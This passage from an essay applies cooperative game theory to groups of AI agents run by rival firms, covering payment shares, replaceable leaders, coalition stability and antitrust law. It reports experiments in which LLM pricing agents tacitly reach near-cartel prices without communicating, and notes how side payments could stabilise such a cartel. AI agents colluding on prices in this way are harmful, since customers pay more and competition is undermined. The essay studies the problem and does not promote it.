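If the group pays registered owners instead of agents, B gets €45 however many agents it runs. B could still set up a shell company to own one of its agents, so the register would have to trace who controls each company.

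Even with a perfect register, B could gain by selling its testing agent to a friendly firm. The group would then have three owners with €30 each, so B and its friend would have €60 to share without anyone lying to the register. Registration also cannot reveal a hidden skill or a secret deal between two owners. Owners can limit these gains by fixing each job's shares in advance, so that a later change in membership does not automatically change everyone's pay.

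### When a second leader appears

A leader can also lose its share without any deception. Suppose a leader and a follower together gain €60 after covering the leader's running costs, and split it equally. Another firm then releases an agent that can lead just as well.

| Situation | Follower | First leader | Second leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, Shapley value | €30 | €30 | – |
| Two rival leaders, Shapley value | €40 | €10 | €10 |
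| Two rival leaders, core | €60 | €0 | €0 |
| Two leaders that act as one, Shapley value | €30 | €15 | €15 |

Under the Shapley value, the first leader loses two thirds of its pay although its work has not changed. This division is still unstable, because the follower and one leader together receive €50 but could get €60 without the other leader. The only division in the core gives the follower everything, because neither leader adds anything when the other is already there.

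Replaceable leaders have a strong reason to protect themselves by acting as one against the follower. Their joint share then rises to €30, from €20 under the Shapley value or from nothing under the nucleolus.

A leader with a share of zero still covers its running costs but recovers none of what it spent to prepare its agent. Suppose it must first spend €100 to adapt the agent to the follower's software, and then earns €30 a job until an equal rival appears. If the chance of a rival appearing after each job is one in three, the leader can expect three paid jobs, worth €90, so it will not invest. This risk is realistic, since *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market for AI models that changes every few months.

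A notice period would help. If the follower has to keep the leader for one more job at the old price, the leader can expect four paid jobs, worth €120, which makes the investment worthwhile. But if a new agent would raise the gain from €60 to €80, the delay costs the group €20. The follower could instead deposit €30 at the start, which the leader keeps if the follower leaves. The leader is as well off as with a notice period, and the follower can switch at once. A much larger deposit would keep the follower with the old agent even when a better one was available. No experiment seems to have tested either arrangement with AI agents.

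Easy switching also weakens the threat of exclusion that makes followers pay, because an excluded firm can immediately join another group. Affonso's games suggest that a model update can turn a reliable partner into a free-rider, so a notice period should cover model changes and give the other owners time to test the new model.

### Do language-model agents form stable groups?

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents form teams to answer questions. Two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama-3-70B. In each round, one agent could join another team or work alone. They counted the result as stable if, within 30 rounds, no agent would choose to move. They ran 400 trials for each way of prompting the agents.

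| Prompt | Stable results | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| State a preference | 41.8% | 64% |
| Reason step by step | 58.4% | 74% |
| Compare skills, overlaps, value and coordination costs | 73.2% | 86% |

Teams were more stable when their agents' preferences were more consistent. In one unstable trial, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team because its preferences kept changing. Teams that could mix models answered more accurately than teams with only one company's models, but they were less stable than all-Claude or all-GPT-4 groups. An owner might therefore lose a good partner just because the partner's agent answers the same question differently the next day.

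The experiment is weak evidence about whether agents would leave for more money. Guo and colleagues calculate a team's value from its members' best skills, subtract a coordination cost, and divide the result equally. By their figures, every agent would earn at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.19 in any team, so all the teams should have broken up. But the experiment counted a team as stable if its members said they preferred to stay. The agents also could not bargain over shares, had no owners, and ran on models from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a test in which rival owners' agents negotiate their shares and can leave for a better offer.

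### Stable for members, costly for customers

The value of a coalition includes only what its members gain. If five firms agree to raise their prices, they may be able to divide the gain in a way that satisfies all of them and is in the core. Their customers pay the higher prices but are not members, so no test of stability includes their loss.

Lee tested whether AI agents reach such outcomes without an agreement. Four agents sold competing products for 200 rounds, setting prices simultaneously. They could see everyone's recent prices but could not communicate, and Lee told them only to maximise long-run profit. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which no seller would gain by changing its own price, was 1.33, and a cartel would have charged 2.05. Moving from the competitive price to the cartel price would raise the sellers' profits by 0.48 per round and cost customers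 0.66.

Lee ran each combination of sellers 20 times, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. The measure of collusion is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

| Sellers | Average price | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Customers' loss, compared with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 119% |
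| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 111% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 101% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 6% |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. Both sellers and customers lost. Using different models did not reliably protect customers either. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but the mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than the others.

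The seller that kept prices high was in much the same position as the truck in front. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest of the fixed opening prices. When two Gemini agents competed with two DeepSeek agents, Gemini settled at 1.85 and DeepSeek at 1.79. The slightly cheaper DeepSeek sellers each earned 87% of the extra profit a cartel would bring, while the Gemini sellers each earned 59%. A transfer from DeepSeek's owners to Gemini's, like the payment that makes a platoon possible, would make this cartel more durable by removing the Gemini owners' reason to cut their price.

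Expecting future business can have the same double effect, making owners more likely to keep promises but also giving sellers more reason to keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profits set prices 57% above the benchmark, while short-sighted ones set them 29% below it. Fear of retaliation may also help keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which agents charged significantly more after researchers inserted worries about price wars into their reasoning.

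Telling agents not to collude may not work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that plain-language instructions can change how agents price. But Lee describes another experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion and outside enforcement did. These are all simulations, though ordinary pricing software has had effects similar to collusion in a real market. A study that Lee cites found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after two local rivals both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

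### What competition law allows

Lee's sellers would be hard to prosecute, because competition law generally requires an agreement and they never made one. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, wants US regulators to confirm that using similar pricing software does not create liability without evidence of coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' prompts and reasoning as well as their prices. It may also be hard to decide which owner to blame, because the seller that led prices up in Lee's mixed markets gained less than those that followed.

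Owners who sign a contract to share costs have clearly made an agreement, so the legal question is what it covers. American courts treat fixing prices or dividing up customers as illegal whatever the firms' reasons, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other joint work. European law can exempt an agreement that restricts competition if customers get a fair share of the benefit and other conditions are met.

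The details are unsettled in the United States. Guidelines from 2000 generally protected joint work between rivals with a combined market share of up to 20%, but regulators withdrew them in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. The FTC asked specifically about algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes restoring the 20% threshold and raising it to 25% for joint research.

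AI companies face the same uncertainty when they discuss slowing development for safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026) reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that AI companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that existing law gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

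Cooperation between rivals often benefits customers. The American Action Forum notes that firms can do research together that none could do alone. In the five-firm example, without an agreement, nobody searches for the fault and the customers of all five firms keep using software that corrupts their data. An agreement to share the cost of the search doesn't need to mention any firm's prices.

The form of the payment can still affect what customers are charged. A follower that pays €25 for a successful repair owes the same amount however much it sells, so the payment gives it no reason to raise its prices. A fee on every sale would make each additional customer more expensive to serve, and the firms could use it to keep prices high. Bids for the leader's job also contain cost information that could help rivals coordinate prices, so a neutral service should collect the bids and keep them private.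 The group may need to withhold the repair from firms that refuse to pay, but it has no good reason to turn away a competitor willing to pay the same €25, whose customers would be left with broken software.
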